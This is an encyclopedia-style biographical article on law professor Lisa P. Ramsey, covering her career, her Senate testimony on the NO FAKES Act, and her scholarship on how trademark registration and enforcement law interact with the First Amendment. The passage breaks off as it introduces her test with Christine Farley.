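# Lisa P. Ramsey: trademark law, free expression and testimony on AI digital replicas

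## Career, teaching and the law she works on

Lisa P. Ramsey is a legal scholar who teaches at the University of San Diego. She studies trademarks, the words, symbols and designs that buyers use to identify the source of goods or services, and especially how a trademark owner's rights can restrict what other people say. She has published on that problem since 2003, and Cambridge University Press released her book on the subject, *Trademarks and Free Speech*, in January 2026.

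On April 30, 2024, Ramsey testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property at a hearing on the NO FAKES Act, then a discussion draft. The bill dealt with digital replicas, which are computer-generated imitations of a person's voice, image or likeness that are nearly indistinguishable from the real one. The other witnesses included the musician FKA twigs and the head of a trade body for digital media companies (Iyer, 2024, *Transcript*). Ramsey discussed what the draft and a similar House bill would mean for the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech (Ramsey, 2024, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

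It made sense for a trademark scholar to testify on digital replicas. A law on digital replicas, like trademark law, gives someone a right to stop others from using a name, a picture or a sound, partly because the public may be fooled. Ramsey had already spent years studying impersonation. In 2010 she published an article on "brandjacking", in which people pose as a trademark owner on a social network, and in 2012 she gave several talks titled "An Impersonation Theory of Trademark Law". On her CV, she describes the NO FAKES Act as a proposed anti-impersonation law.

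### From advertising to trademark litigation

Ramsey first planned to go into advertising. She studied communication at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with an emphasis on business, and belonged to the university's advertising club. She decided on law school after taking a media law class that covered free speech disputes under the First Amendment, she told the trade magazine World Intellectual Property Review (Bolger, 2021, *Career series*). She earned her bachelor's degree in 1993 and stayed at UCLA for law school.

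She graduated from the law school in 1996 as a member of the Order of the Coif, a national honor society for law graduates, and received an award in one of her constitutional law courses. She was also on the UCLA Law Review, which published her first article that year. The article was about a federal rule of procedure and when a party may allege facts it does not yet have evidence for.

From 1996 to 1997 she clerked for Judge Rebecca Beach Smith of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in Norfolk. She then worked until 2002 in the intellectual property litigation group of Gray Cary Ware & Freidenrich in San Diego, a firm that is now part of DLA Piper. She had earlier worked on intellectual property cases there as a summer associate.

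That year she left the firm to live outside the United States for six months, and while abroad she decided to try for a job as a law professor. In Dublin she wrote "Descriptive Trademarks and the First Amendment", which the Tennessee Law Review published in 2003. She has pursued its argument ever since, and she arrived at it before her academic career began, after five years of litigating for a firm's clients. Back in San Diego, she did appellate work with another former Gray Cary lawyer in 2003 and 2004 while she interviewed at law schools.

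### The University of San Diego

The University of San Diego hired her as an assistant professor in 2004. She became an associate professor in 2006 and a full professor with tenure in 2009, and she still held that post in 2026.

Ramsey lists six courses on her CV: Trademark Law, Trademark Litigation, International Intellectual Property, an Intellectual Property Survey, an Intellectual Property Seminar and Civil Procedure. None is specifically on the First Amendment. She came to free speech through trademark law, and her constitutional arguments tend to start from a particular trademark rule and the people it stops from speaking.

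Ramsey is a founding member of the University of San Diego School of Law's Center for Intellectual Property Law and Markets, which trains students in intellectual property law and in how clients use it to compete. The center's web page lists David McGowan and Ted Sichelman as its directors. She chaired the law school's curriculum committee from 2011 to 2019 and later served on its academic review and appointments committees.

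The school gave her its Class of 1975 Endowed Professorship for 2017–2018 and its Thorsnes Prize for Outstanding Legal Scholarship for 2020–2021. The school's announcement of her book, Corder's *USD School of Law Professor Lisa P. Ramsey Publishes Trademarks and Free Speech*, mentions both honors. In July 2025 the San Diego Business Journal named her one of its Women of Influence in Law. The panel at the school's February 2026 launch of the book consisted of M. Margaret McKeown, a senior federal appeals judge, and a trial lawyer from DLA Piper, according to the University of San Diego School of Law's *Book Launch* (2026) notice.

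### Professional service and work abroad

Much of Ramsey's committee work has been for associations of practising lawyers and trademark owners, whose clients and members often want broader rights than she thinks wise. At the International Trademark Association, she served on the academic committee (2014–2015), the subcommittee for model law guidelines (2016–2019) and the enforcement committee (2020–2021). She worked on the 2019 update of the guidelines, which set out what the association thinks a trademark statute should contain. She has sat on the trademark law committee of the American Intellectual Property Law Association since 2019. She told Bolger that her committee work included commenting on proposed legislation, drafting revisions to the model laws and discussing with attorneys what to put in amicus briefs, which non-parties file to advise a court.

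She was a visiting scholar at Melbourne Law School in February and March 2011 and spent a week at Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, in October 2017. She also spoke to Canada's trademark examiners in Ottawa in 2016 and at New Zealand's intellectual property office in 2017. Michal Bobek, an Advocate General who advised the EU's Court of Justice, cited her 2016 article on whether free speech includes a right to trademark protection.

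She lectured abroad more often as the book neared publication. The Public Policy Institute (2025) at the University of Auckland co-hosted a public lecture by her in March 2025. The Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, IViR (2025), announced the same talk, *Balancing Trademark and Free Speech Rights in Trademark Registration and Enforcement Laws*, for April 4, and Edinburgh Law School (2025) announced it for April 11. On May 14, 2026, she presented the finished book at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law (2026). IViR (2026) listed her on a September panel comparing Australian, American and EU law. She also discussed the subject on panels at San Diego Comic-Con in 2023 and 2024, explaining to comic book creators what recent Supreme Court decisions meant for them.

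### The legal background

The law protects trademarks because they help shoppers and encourage companies to maintain quality. If a company sells tea under the made-up name Tobbin, a shopper who liked it can look for the name to find the same maker's tea again. The company has a reason to keep the tea good because shoppers associate its quality with the name.

In the abstract for the University of Aberdeen's *CCL Seminar*, Ramsey describes trademark laws as government regulations of expression. She points out that owners and others also use marks to inform, voice opinions and decorate. For example, a grocer may use a brand name to say what is on the shelf, a columnist may use it to complain about the price, and someone else may want it on a mug because the word is funny. Ramsey argues that some trademark laws now stifle messages that mislead nobody.

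**Registration and enforcement.** Two bodies of rules apply to Tobbin. Registration law governs which trademarks a government office will accept and record. If the company applies to the US Patent and Trademark Office, an examiner checks the name against a list of grounds for refusal. If the examiner refuses, the company misses out on some legal advantages but may keep printing the name on its boxes. Enforcement law governs when the company can get a court to order someone else to stop using the name.

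The two are connected because a registration gives its owner something to cite when objecting to other people's use of the mark. In a 2011 lecture in Australia, Ramsey used the example of a firm that had registered "Change Rocks" for jewelry. According to the abstract of the University of Queensland's *How trademark law harms free speech and what to do about it*, the firm claimed that Barack Obama's presidential campaign needed its permission to sell T-shirts and other memorabilia with those words.

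**Infringement and dilution.** Tobbin can sue on two main grounds. The first is infringement, which means using another's trademark in a way likely to confuse people about source, sponsorship or affiliation. A clear example is a rival selling "Tobbyn" tea in a similar box. Including sponsorship and affiliation makes infringement much broader. If a novelist calls a book *The Tobbin Murders*, the company might argue that readers will think it approved the title.

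The law sets no fixed number of readers who would have to think so. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who works on the First Amendment and trademarks, gives the full standard as likely confusion among a substantial number of reasonable consumers. Tushnet (2026), in *Amicus in Rise & Shine*, summarises a brief she filed for a group of trademark scholars in a Supreme Court case about whether a trademark's "strength", one of the factors courts weigh in deciding on confusion, is a matter of fact or of law. She answers that confusion as a whole mixes the two, because judges have to decide what counts as substantial, as reasonable and as confusion.

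Courts assume, for instance, that a suggestive name, which takes some imagination to connect with the product, is stronger than a descriptive one that buyers have learned to link with a single seller. For tea, "Hearthside" would be suggestive and "Strong Black" descriptive. On that assumption, confusion is more likely with "Hearthside", all else being equal, but according to Tushnet no trial court has ever tested such propositions. This matters for free speech because the standard includes judgments about how much confusion is too much. A court can therefore require more confusion before ruling against a novelist than against a rival tea seller, whereas a pure measurement would leave little to argue about except the quality of the survey.

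The second ground is dilution, which only owners of famous marks can claim. It covers uses that weaken a mark's distinctiveness or harm its reputation, whether or not anyone is confused. If Tobbin were famous, it might sue the maker of Tobbin motor oil, even though no buyer would think the tea company made the oil. Owners often plead both grounds together, as Louis Vuitton did against Haute Diggity Dog, which sold dog toys called "Chewy Vuiton", another of Ramsey's examples in 2011. Dilution is harder than the first ground to reconcile with free speech because it lacks the usual justification for trademark law, which is that it protects buyers from deception.

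**Content and viewpoint.** A law is content-based if an official has to look at what the words mean to apply it. A content-based law is also viewpoint-based if it favors one opinion over another. Suppose Tobbin wants to register two slogans for its tea, "Senator Hale Is a Treasure" and "Senator Hale Is a Crook". US law bars the registration of a living person's name without that person's consent. This rule is content-based because the examiner has to read the slogans to apply it, but it isn't viewpoint-based because it blocks both the praise and the insult. A ban on disparaging trademarks is viewpoint-based because, taken by itself, it would allow the first slogan and block the second.

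The Supreme Court struck down the ban on registering disparaging marks in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) and the ban on immoral or scandalous marks in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), but in *Vidal v. Elster* (2024) it upheld the rule against registering a living person's name without their consent. According to Alt Legal's *Give Speech a Chance* (2026), a notice for a webinar Ramsey gave to trademark lawyers, these decisions show that some content-based trademark laws will survive.

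Commercial speech does no more than propose a transaction, as in "Tobbin, twenty bags for four dollars." It gets less constitutional protection than other speech, and the government may ban it if it is misleading, so a law against selling counterfeit Tobbin raises no serious First Amendment problem. A newspaper report on Tobbin's plantations is fully protected. So is a T-shirt that reads "Tobbin Underpays Its Pickers", even though the seller makes money from it, because the shirt also expresses an opinion. Ramsey notes in her abstract for the University of Aberdeen that infringement law in the United States can reach noncommercial uses of a trademark as well as advertisements.

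When someone challenges a law that limits speech, courts ask how good the government's reason is and how closely the law fits it. Limits on commercial speech that is not misleading face intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. For example, a company that wanted to advertise its tea as "cheaper than Tobbin" might challenge a statute that banned any mention of a competitor's brand in an advertisement. The government could say that it wanted to prevent confusion, which is a substantial interest. But an advertisement that names Tobbin as the competitor confuses hardly anyone, and a narrower law against misleading comparisons would address the government's concern, so the statute should fail.

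Courts apply strict scrutiny to most content-based limits on fully protected speech, which means a limit must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. A law that let Tobbin suppress the T-shirt about its pickers would have to pass this test. Sparing a tea company embarrassment is very unlikely to count as a compelling interest. Preventing fraud on buyers might, but then the law could cover only shirts that deceive people about who made them, and shoppers are very unlikely to think Tobbin made a shirt accusing it of underpaying its workers.

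## How the First Amendment applies to trademark law

American courts seldom apply intermediate or strict scrutiny to trademark law, although judges who rule for trademark owners often order someone to stop using a word. *Increasing First Amendment Scrutiny of Trademark Law* (Ramsey, 2008) seeks to explain why and argues that courts should apply such scrutiny more often. The article covers only enforcement law. The Supreme Court took up registration before enforcement, and Ramsey's views on registration were quite different.

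### Why courts seldom asked the question

Part of the explanation is that the Supreme Court treated commercial advertising as outside the First Amendment until 1976. That year it struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, but it still allowed governments to prohibit misleading advertisements. Older trademark law mostly stopped sellers from passing off their goods as a competitor's, so it raised little First Amendment concern.

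Congress and the courts then expanded trademark law. They protected descriptive words that buyers had come to link with one seller, gave owners of famous marks a claim for dilution, and began to recognize claims based on confusion about sponsorship or approval. Judges mostly kept their earlier approach to the First Amendment. Some held that a lawsuit between two private companies involves no government action, as a federal court in Michigan did as late as 2007. Others said that a mark used to identify a product's source isn't "speech", or assumed that every infringing use in commerce must be misleading. Many defendants never raised the First Amendment.

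Ramsey answers the Michigan court by citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a private libel suit because a state court had used its power to punish speech. A court uses the same kind of power when it issues an injunction in a trademark case. To show that a mark is speech, she points out that defendants are liable only because their use of the mark told the public something. Both answers are convincing, and the Supreme Court has since treated trademarks as speech.

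Her argument about misleading speech is more contestable. She thinks a use can be confusing enough to infringe without being misleading enough to lose constitutional protection. Under the Supreme Court's commercial speech cases, an advertisement loses protection if it has actually deceived people or is inherently likely to, but keeps some if it is only potentially misleading. Trademark owners can win without proving actual confusion, even when most people in a survey were not confused. The insurer Mutual of Omaha won an injunction against "Mutant of Omaha" T-shirts, which carried an anti-nuclear message, although only 12 percent of those surveyed thought the company went along with the shirts.

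In another case, 58 percent of respondents thought a magazine needed Anheuser-Busch's approval to print a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily", but only 6 percent thought the brewer had produced it. The larger figure measures what people believe about trademark law. They may believe approval is required because courts have enforced trademarks so broadly. If so, broad enforcement helps create the confusion for which courts hold defendants liable.

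### Whether trademark law's own limits are enough

The best reply to Ramsey is that trademark law already protects speech without relying on the Constitution. Federal dilution law exempts noncommercial uses. Sellers may use a descriptive word to describe their own goods. Under the test from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), a film title that includes someone's mark doesn't infringe unless the mark has no artistic relevance to the film or the title explicitly misleads people about its source or content. The Supreme Court narrowed that test in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023). Many judges and scholars prefer these doctrines because courts are supposed to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds. Speakers often win without a constitutional ruling, as the maker of the "Chewy Vuiton" dog toys did.

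Ramsey notes that it reportedly spent more than $300,000 on legal fees to do so. She argues that most people who receive a threatening letter will give up instead, because multi-factor tests make the outcome hard to predict and judges are often reluctant to dismiss a case early.

That is a good argument for clearer rules but a weaker one for constitutional scrutiny, because a First Amendment defense also costs money to litigate and intermediate scrutiny isn't very predictable either. Ramsey takes account of this. She would have legislatures write clear exemptions first, courts create them where legislatures don't, and judges strike down a statute only when they can't read it in a way that protects speech.

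### Whether refusing registration restricts speech

Simon Tam named his Asian American rock band The Slants to reclaim a slur, then applied to register the name as a trademark. The Patent and Trademark Office refused because the name might disparage people of Asian descent. In December 2015 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the office's decisions, held that the ban on registering disparaging marks was unconstitutional. In *A Free Speech Right to Trademark Protection?*, Ramsey (2016) urged the Supreme Court not to affirm that decision.

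This may seem an odd position for someone who wants more First Amendment scrutiny, but it followed from the way she divided up a free speech claim. Under her framework, a challenger has to establish six things:

1. The government acted.
2. It suppressed or punished expression, or harmed it in some other way that courts recognize.
3. The use of the mark counts as expression.
4. The speaker is a private party and not the government.
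5. The expression doesn't belong to an unprotected category, such as fraud.
6. The law fails the relevant level of scrutiny.

Ramsey thought Tam's claim failed at the second step because his band could keep calling itself The Slants without its members being fined or jailed. She added that granting a registration can silence more people than refusing one, since the owner can cite it in letters to everyone else who uses the word. She saw whether to register offensive marks as a policy question for Congress.

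This argument is weak because registration brings valuable benefits, namely nationwide priority, a presumption that the mark is valid, and help from customs officers against counterfeits. Tam told *Rolling Stone* that many bands can't get a record deal without a registered trademark. A government that gives these benefits only to people with inoffensive names puts pressure on what people say. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Rodney Smolla, a First Amendment scholar and law school dean, argued that the distinction between rights and privileges, which once let governments attach almost any condition to a benefit, is no longer sound constitutional law.

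Tushnet (2016), in *The First Amendment Walks into a Bar*, also thought the Federal Circuit was wrong, mainly because of the consequences. Almost every ground for refusing registration depends on a mark's content. If courts struck down the disparagement ban for that reason, they could save the rest of the registration system only by drawing unprincipled distinctions. She saw the case as a sign that free speech doctrine had grown broad enough to threaten ordinary economic regulation.

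### *Tam* and *Brunetti*

All eight Justices who took part in *Matal v. Tam* ruled for Tam in June 2017. They held that registering a private trademark doesn't make it government speech, and that the disparagement ban discriminated by viewpoint.

The justices split evenly over which test to apply. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four, said the ban failed even intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the government has no legitimate interest in preventing people from expressing offensive ideas. If the aim was to keep discrimination out of commerce, he wrote, the ban was far too broad, since this "happy-talk clause" covered insults to any person or institution. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four, said the law required more rigorous scrutiny because it discriminated by viewpoint.

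The Court therefore rejected Ramsey's argument at the second step, because losing the benefits of registration was enough for the First Amendment to apply, even though the band could keep its name. Ramsey accepted the ruling, and in a SCOTUSblog post that month, *Increasing First Amendment scrutiny of trademark law after Matal v. Tam*, she stressed that the Justices had been unanimous. In July, in The Regulatory Review's *The First Amendment Protects Offensive Trademarks*, she wrote that the decision cleared the way for challenges to other trademark provisions, such as the ban on immoral or scandalous marks. She also pointed out that the Court had been more lenient with copyright, upholding statutes without heightened review because Congress had not altered copyright's traditional contours.

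The challenge to the ban on immoral or scandalous marks reached the Court in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019). Erik Brunetti had applied to register FUCT for his clothing line, and the Patent and Trademark Office refused because the word sounded like profanity. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six Justices, held that the ban discriminated by viewpoint because it favored marks that fit conventional morality over marks that defied it. For example, the office had registered "Jesus Died for You" for clothing but refused "Bong Hits 4 Jesus". All nine Justices agreed that the ban on "immoral" marks was invalid. Three would have kept the ban on "scandalous" marks by limiting it to obscene, vulgar or profane ones, which they saw as a rule about how people express an opinion rather than which opinion they express.

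Tam, in *Matal v. Tam Is Still Rewriting Free Speech Law*, writes that most experts expected the ruling to be narrow, but nine years later it appears in cases about social media regulation and professional speech. Farley (2017), in *Free speech comes to trademark law*, remarked that the Court had settled some First Amendment questions while opening new trademark ones. The Court had not said how to judge a viewpoint-neutral trademark law, or whether the usual tests apply when one private party sues another.

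### The questions in order: Victor's Secret

In 2018 Ramsey took up those open questions in the Houston Law Review, using her six elements and adding advice on how to choose the level of scrutiny. One of her examples was the dispute over Victor's Secret, Victor Moseley's Kentucky shop, which sold sex toys and other products.

After lawyers for Victoria's Secret complained, Moseley changed the name to Victor's Little Secret, but the company still sued. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the dilution statute then in force required proof of actual dilution. In 2006 Congress replaced it with a statute that requires only likely dilution. Marvin Johnson of the American Civil Liberties Union had told lawmakers that this change would increase the danger to speech. Victoria's Secret won under the new standard, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2010.

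Ramsey first asks whether the law restricts speech or only withholds a benefit. The court order that Moseley stop using a name clearly restricted speech. After *Tam*, withholding a benefit can also be enough to raise a First Amendment issue.

Ramsey argues that dilution law is content-based because a judge has to compare the two names and what they bring to mind. She goes further and calls it viewpoint-based, because it suppresses messages that clash with the famous brand's image.

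Then she asks whether the speech is misleading and whether it is commercial. Victoria's Secret did not have to show that the name misled anyone to bring its dilution claim, and a shop name is commercial speech. Those answers point to intermediate scrutiny. If Ramsey is right about viewpoint discrimination, a stricter test should apply, but she thinks the law fails either test.

The remaining question is whether dilution law passes First Amendment scrutiny. The government has a substantial interest in preventing deception, but dilution law applies even when no one is deceived. It also has a substantial interest in fair competition, but the two businesses may not compete. Dilution law does little to help shoppers identify products, because "Victoria's Secret" still refers to the lingerie company even if a shopper has to think for a moment.

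Ramsey argues that the remaining interest, protecting the owner's investment in the brand as property, isn't substantial. Several companies can use the same word at once, as Delta airlines and Delta faucets do, whereas the owner of a stolen car can no longer use it. She compares such protection to selling words to the highest bidder. Even if the interest were substantial, she finds too little evidence that uses like Moseley's harm famous marks or that the law prevents the harm. She also objects to the law's breadth, because it applies across industries and there is no official list of famous marks for a small business to check.

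Ramsey concludes that dilution law is unconstitutional when applied to commercial speech that doesn't mislead anyone. Because the federal statute exempts noncommercial uses and doesn't require confusion, her conclusion would leave very little of it in force.

Defenders of dilution law can say it is viewpoint-neutral because it protects every famous mark, whatever that mark expresses. Ramsey replies that courts should look at the message the law suppresses, not the one it protects. Her argument is stronger for tarnishment, which is harm to a famous mark's reputation, than for blurring, which is loss of distinctiveness. Courts often find tarnishment because a product is sexual or otherwise distasteful, and *Tam* treated giving offense as a viewpoint. But in a blurring case, someone who sells motor oil under the name of a famous tea isn't expressing an opinion about the tea.

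Ramsey's argument under intermediate scrutiny doesn't need the point about viewpoint, but it depends on the evidence of harm staying weak. A 1987 Supreme Court decision also weighs against it. The Court upheld a statute that let the US Olympic Committee control commercial uses of "Olympic" without proof of confusion, partly to stop others from exploiting the word's goodwill. Ramsey doubts that the Court would accept that reasoning today when nobody is misled.

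She is much less critical of the rest of trademark law. In her view, ordinary infringement claims between competitors are constitutional because they concern misleading commercial speech. When the accused use is noncommercial, she wants courts either to reject the claim or to apply strict scrutiny. A claim might survive that test if, say, a political group misled people by taking another group's name. She expected most registration rules to survive too. Refusing to register a generic word such as "computer" for computers, for example, leaves everyone free to use the word. But she wrote in 2018 that registration rules not aimed at deception or obscenity had to satisfy at least intermediate scrutiny.

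### *Elster* and the limits of heightened scrutiny

Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark for shirts. The phrase came from a joke in the 2016 Republican primary, and Elster also meant it as a comment on Donald Trump's policies. The Patent and Trademark Office refused because the mark named a living person without his consent. In February 2022 the Federal Circuit held that the refusal violated the First Amendment, since it burdened criticism of a public figure.

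Ramsey wrote about *Vidal v. Elster* three times on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog. Her March 2022 post discussed the registration of political messages for merchandise. In November 2023, the month the Supreme Court heard the case, she published "Evaluating the Constitutionality of Viewpoint-Neutral Trademark Registration Laws That Do Not Restrict Speech". In the title, she repeats her 2016 position that trademark registration laws do not restrict speech, but limits it to viewpoint-neutral laws, as *Tam* required.

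In June 2024 all nine Justices upheld the refusal. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the rule on names is content-based but viewpoint-neutral. He reasoned that it did not need heightened scrutiny because trademark law has always depended on content and existed alongside the First Amendment, and because courts had long restricted the use of other people's names as marks.

Five of the nine Justices accepted this reliance on history. Justice Amy Coney Barrett would instead have asked whether the restriction was reasonable given the trademark system's purpose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, compared registration to other government benefits and noted that Elster could still sell his shirts.

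In her third post, two weeks later, Ramsey argued that a content-based registration law doesn't need heightened scrutiny if it is viewpoint-neutral. She and the Court agreed on this, but the majority did not adopt her reason, which was that refusing to register a mark doesn't restrict speech. Sotomayor's opinion, which had three votes, came closest to that reasoning.

Her view had changed, but not by much. She gave up her defense of the disparagement ban after *Tam* rejected it. In 2016 she said the First Amendment did not apply to viewpoint-neutral rules. In 2018 she called for at least intermediate scrutiny of them, and in 2024 she said heightened scrutiny was unnecessary. Lawyers usually count intermediate scrutiny as heightened, and in that sense the 2024 position was a partial return to the 2016 one. She had left room for it in 2018 by listing as an open question whether registration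 should have its own, more lenient framework.

*Elster* did not decide whether dilution law is constitutional. The majority said it was not setting out a framework for every viewpoint-neutral trademark restriction, and Sotomayor's reasoning about benefits wouldn't help Victoria's Secret, which wanted a court to stop someone from using a name. History wouldn't help the company much either, since the first state dilution statute dates from 1947 and the first federal one from 1995. But *Elster* weakens a premise of Ramsey's work on enforcement, that courts must apply the same tests to content-based trademark laws as to other content-based laws. Trademark owners can now answer that five Justices treated dependence on content as a normal feature of trademark law.

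## What she would keep out of trademark ownership, and which uses she would allow

Most of Ramsey's practical proposals would change trademark doctrine without requiring a court to strike down a statute. She wants companies to own fewer words and designs, and other people to have more freedom to use the marks companies do own. She started with ownership, in an article published the year before she became a professor.

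### Descriptive words

Under American law, a company can own a descriptive name, such as 24 Hour Fitness for health clubs, once buyers have come to link it with one seller ("acquired distinctiveness"). Ramsey (2003) argued in *Descriptive Trademarks and the First Amendment* that exclusive rights in such names are unconstitutional.

Ramsey applied intermediate scrutiny to trademark rights in descriptive words. For example, a company that owns "Strong Black" for tea might sue a rival for printing those words on its own box. If the rival's tea is strong and black, the words are true, and Ramsey reasoned that another firm's claim to them doesn't make them misleading. The government therefore has to justify the restriction. It has a substantial interest in helping shoppers tell one maker's tea from another's, but descriptive marks serve that interest poorly because the words keep their ordinary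 meaning. The restriction is also broader than necessary, since the company could have picked a name such as "Hearthside". Ramsey concluded that the government should protect only inherently distinctive marks, which the law treats as signs of source from their first use.

Her point about truth is hard to answer. Her claim that descriptive marks do little for shoppers is weaker, because the law protects these marks only after buyers have learned to connect them with a seller. If American Airlines lost the rights in its name, another carrier could sell tickets under it. A narrower remedy, the descriptive fair use defense, already lets a rival call its tea strong and black as long as it doesn't use the words as its brand. Ramsey finds that defense too narrow, but by 2020 she had moved from whether courts could protect a name like American Airlines to how they should assess it.

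A country that adopted her 2003 proposal would also have to consider its treaty obligations. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect trademarks but permits limited exceptions, such as fair use of descriptive terms. Ramsey wrote about free speech and these international obligations in the Yale Journal of International Law in 2010. In a later talk, according to notes by Tushnet (2013), she said countries could exclude some subject matter from protection, narrow the scope of rights, add defenses or restrict remedies. She suggested that some might refuse to protect descriptive terms even after buyers linked them with one seller.

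Following Bill McGeveran, another trademark scholar, she recommended building such limits into trademark law itself, which a legislature can do even if its constitution has nothing like the First Amendment. Her menu of options depends on treaties leaving countries a good deal of room. That is easy to accept for defenses, because the agreement expressly allows them. It is more doubtful that countries may refuse outright to protect descriptive marks, because the agreement makes any sign that can distinguish one firm's goods eligible for registration.

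### Inherently valuable expression

In a 2018 book chapter, Ramsey wrote about "inherently valuable expression", her term for words, symbols and product features that already carried meaning or value for the public before anyone claimed them as trademarks. People may want "I Love You" on a bracelet, or the color black with a bunch of flowers, for what it conveys, even though neither describes the product.

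The chapter appeared in a collection on non-traditional marks, such as colors, shapes and scents. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that almost anything capable of carrying meaning can serve as a trademark. T-Mobile has registered magenta, Lego the shape of its Minifigure and Hasbro the smell of Play-Doh.

A company that owns a made-up name such as Clorox deprives no one else of a word they had a use for. But if one florist owned black packaging, other florists would lose a color that customers associate with mourning, elegance and Halloween. In 2013, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which hears appeals within the Patent and Trademark Office, refused to register black for floral packaging, under a rule against owning features that competitors need.

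An earlier meaning alone can't rule out a trademark, or Apple couldn't own its name for computers. The meaning must be one that people want from that kind of product. Ramsey accepts this and thinks "I Love You" might work as a computer brand. An examiner therefore has to judge each phrase against particular goods rather than use a fixed list of forbidden phrases.

### Phrases that fail to function as trademarks

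Trademark law already has a rule that can keep much of this out of ownership. A phrase or design that the public doesn't see as identifying a product's source "fails to function" as a trademark, and the trademark office can refuse to register it. Ramsey (2020), in *Using Failure to Function Doctrine to Protect Free Speech and Competition*, urged examiners and courts to apply the rule more often. She was responding to Alexandra Roberts, a trademark scholar who had argued that courts neglect it.

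Courts usually ask only whether a mark is distinctive. They sort words on a scale from generic through descriptive, suggestive and arbitrary to fanciful, and treat the last three as inherently distinctive. "I Love You" neither names nor describes jewelry, so it counts as arbitrary, like Apple for computers. Yet a shopper who sees it on a bracelet will read it as a message. The appeal board refused to register it in 2018, noting how much jewelry already carried the phrase.

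Ramsey's best example is the pun "Lettuce Turnip the Beet". A company called LTTB applied to register it for clothing and other goods, and the trademark office refused because the pun, printed prominently on the product, was only decoration. LTTB then sent in evidence of the pun on labels and hangtags, where shoppers expect to find a brand name. The office accepted this evidence and granted four registrations.

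LTTB later sued Redbubble, an online marketplace, over shirts and other goods decorated with the pun. In 2019 a federal court in California ruled for Redbubble. The court had evidence that people bought such goods for the joke and not because of LTTB's reputation, and it held that LTTB couldn't use trademark law to become the only seller of products displaying the pun. LTTB could still sue anyone who put the phrase on a label or hangtag in a way likely to confuse buyers about the source of the goods. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 2021.

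Ramsey approved of the result, but under her approach the office would have refused the registrations in the first place. A hangtag can fix the problem when a phrase fails to function as a trademark because of where the company puts it. Ramsey considers the hangtag irrelevant for common slogans, memes and religious symbols on "expressive merchandise", such as T-shirts, mugs and stickers, because the problem is the slogan or symbol itself. She would have examiners and judges presume that these aren't trademarks. At a minimum, she would require substantial evidence that a majority of consumers see the phrase as identifying the product's source. That is a high bar, since some courts have accepted 37 percent as enough to show that a mark has acquired distinctiveness.

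An early refusal matters because owners can use a registration against competitors without going to court. After one author registered "Cocky" for a series of romance novels, other authors retitled their books and Amazon suspended sales of competing titles. Once a registration is five years old, nobody can petition to cancel it for failure to function. Ramsey wants Congress to remove that limit.

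She also wants courts to read existing registrations narrowly. Caterpillar, the construction equipment maker, has registered the word "Cat" for clothing. It cited that registration when it tried to cancel the clothing registration of Cat & Cloud, a California coffee company, although most people who see the plain word on a shirt would think of the animal.

Whether a phrase functions as a trademark depends on what the public perceives, but Ramsey would often let judges decide without evidence of that perception, using only the complaint and common sense. This is safe for "I Love You" on a bracelet, but less safe in her example of Gene Simmons of the band Kiss, who applied in 2017 to register the devil's horns hand gesture for live performances and withdrew the application when other musicians complained.

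Ramsey imagines him suing a competitor with a survey showing that fans associate the gesture with him. She argues that audiences would see it as part of the show, and that a court should reject the claim as a matter of law even if some people do see it as his mark. A judge who did that would partly be deciding what musicians ought to be free to use. That may be a good reason to refuse the claim, but the statutory test is only whether the sign identifies a source. Yoshino, in *Failure to Function*, notes that some commentators have criticized inconsistent application of the doctrine, which is likely if examiners mix policy judgments with findings about how the public perceives a sign.

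### *Rogers* and the dog toy

Tighter rules on ownership don't help someone who wants to use a plainly valid mark. For films, books and songs, the main protection came from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), in which the actress and dancer Ginger Rogers sued over the title of the film *Ginger and Fred*, saying it falsely implied her endorsement. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for the film's producers. It required trademark owners to show that a title is either artistically irrelevant or explicitly misleading. A survey showing that some people misunderstood the title isn't enough.

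Linford (2024) argues in *Retrenching Speech Protective Thresholds in Trademark Law* that no court took up the *Rogers* test more eagerly than the Ninth Circuit. It applied the test to the content of video games and eventually to a dog toy. Another court complained that such broad readings put "a fist on the scale" in favor of expression.

The toy was VIP Products' "Bad Spaniels", a squeaky imitation of a Jack Daniel's bottle with "the Old No. 2" in place of "Old No. 7" and a disclaimer on the back of the packaging. Jack Daniel's demanded that VIP stop selling it, and VIP sued in 2014. The trial judge used the ordinary confusion test, found infringement and dilution, and barred the sales. The Ninth Circuit held that the judge should have applied *Rogers* because the toy was an expressive work.

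In June 2023 the Supreme Court held that *Rogers* doesn't apply when the defendant uses the mark as a trademark, to show the source of its own goods. Courts must then use the ordinary likelihood-of-confusion test, but the joke is still relevant, because people are unlikely to think a company is mocking its own product. The Court didn't decide whether *Rogers* is good law for other uses. Ramsey (2023) wrote in *Resolving Conflicts Between Trademark and Free Speech Rights After Jack Daniel's* that many trademark lawyers and professors had hoped for more guidance. In January 2025, after more than ten years of litigation, the trial court found that the toy didn't infringe but ruled for Jack Daniel's on dilution.

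### The Farley and Ramsey test

Ramsey and Christine Haight Farley, a law professor at American University, wanted a test that would cover more uses than *Rogers* and let judges end weak cases early. In *Raising the Threshold for Trademark Infringement to Protect Free Expression* (Farley and Ramsey 2023), they proposed one that applies to any product, so a judge needn't decide whether a dog toy is an expressive work.

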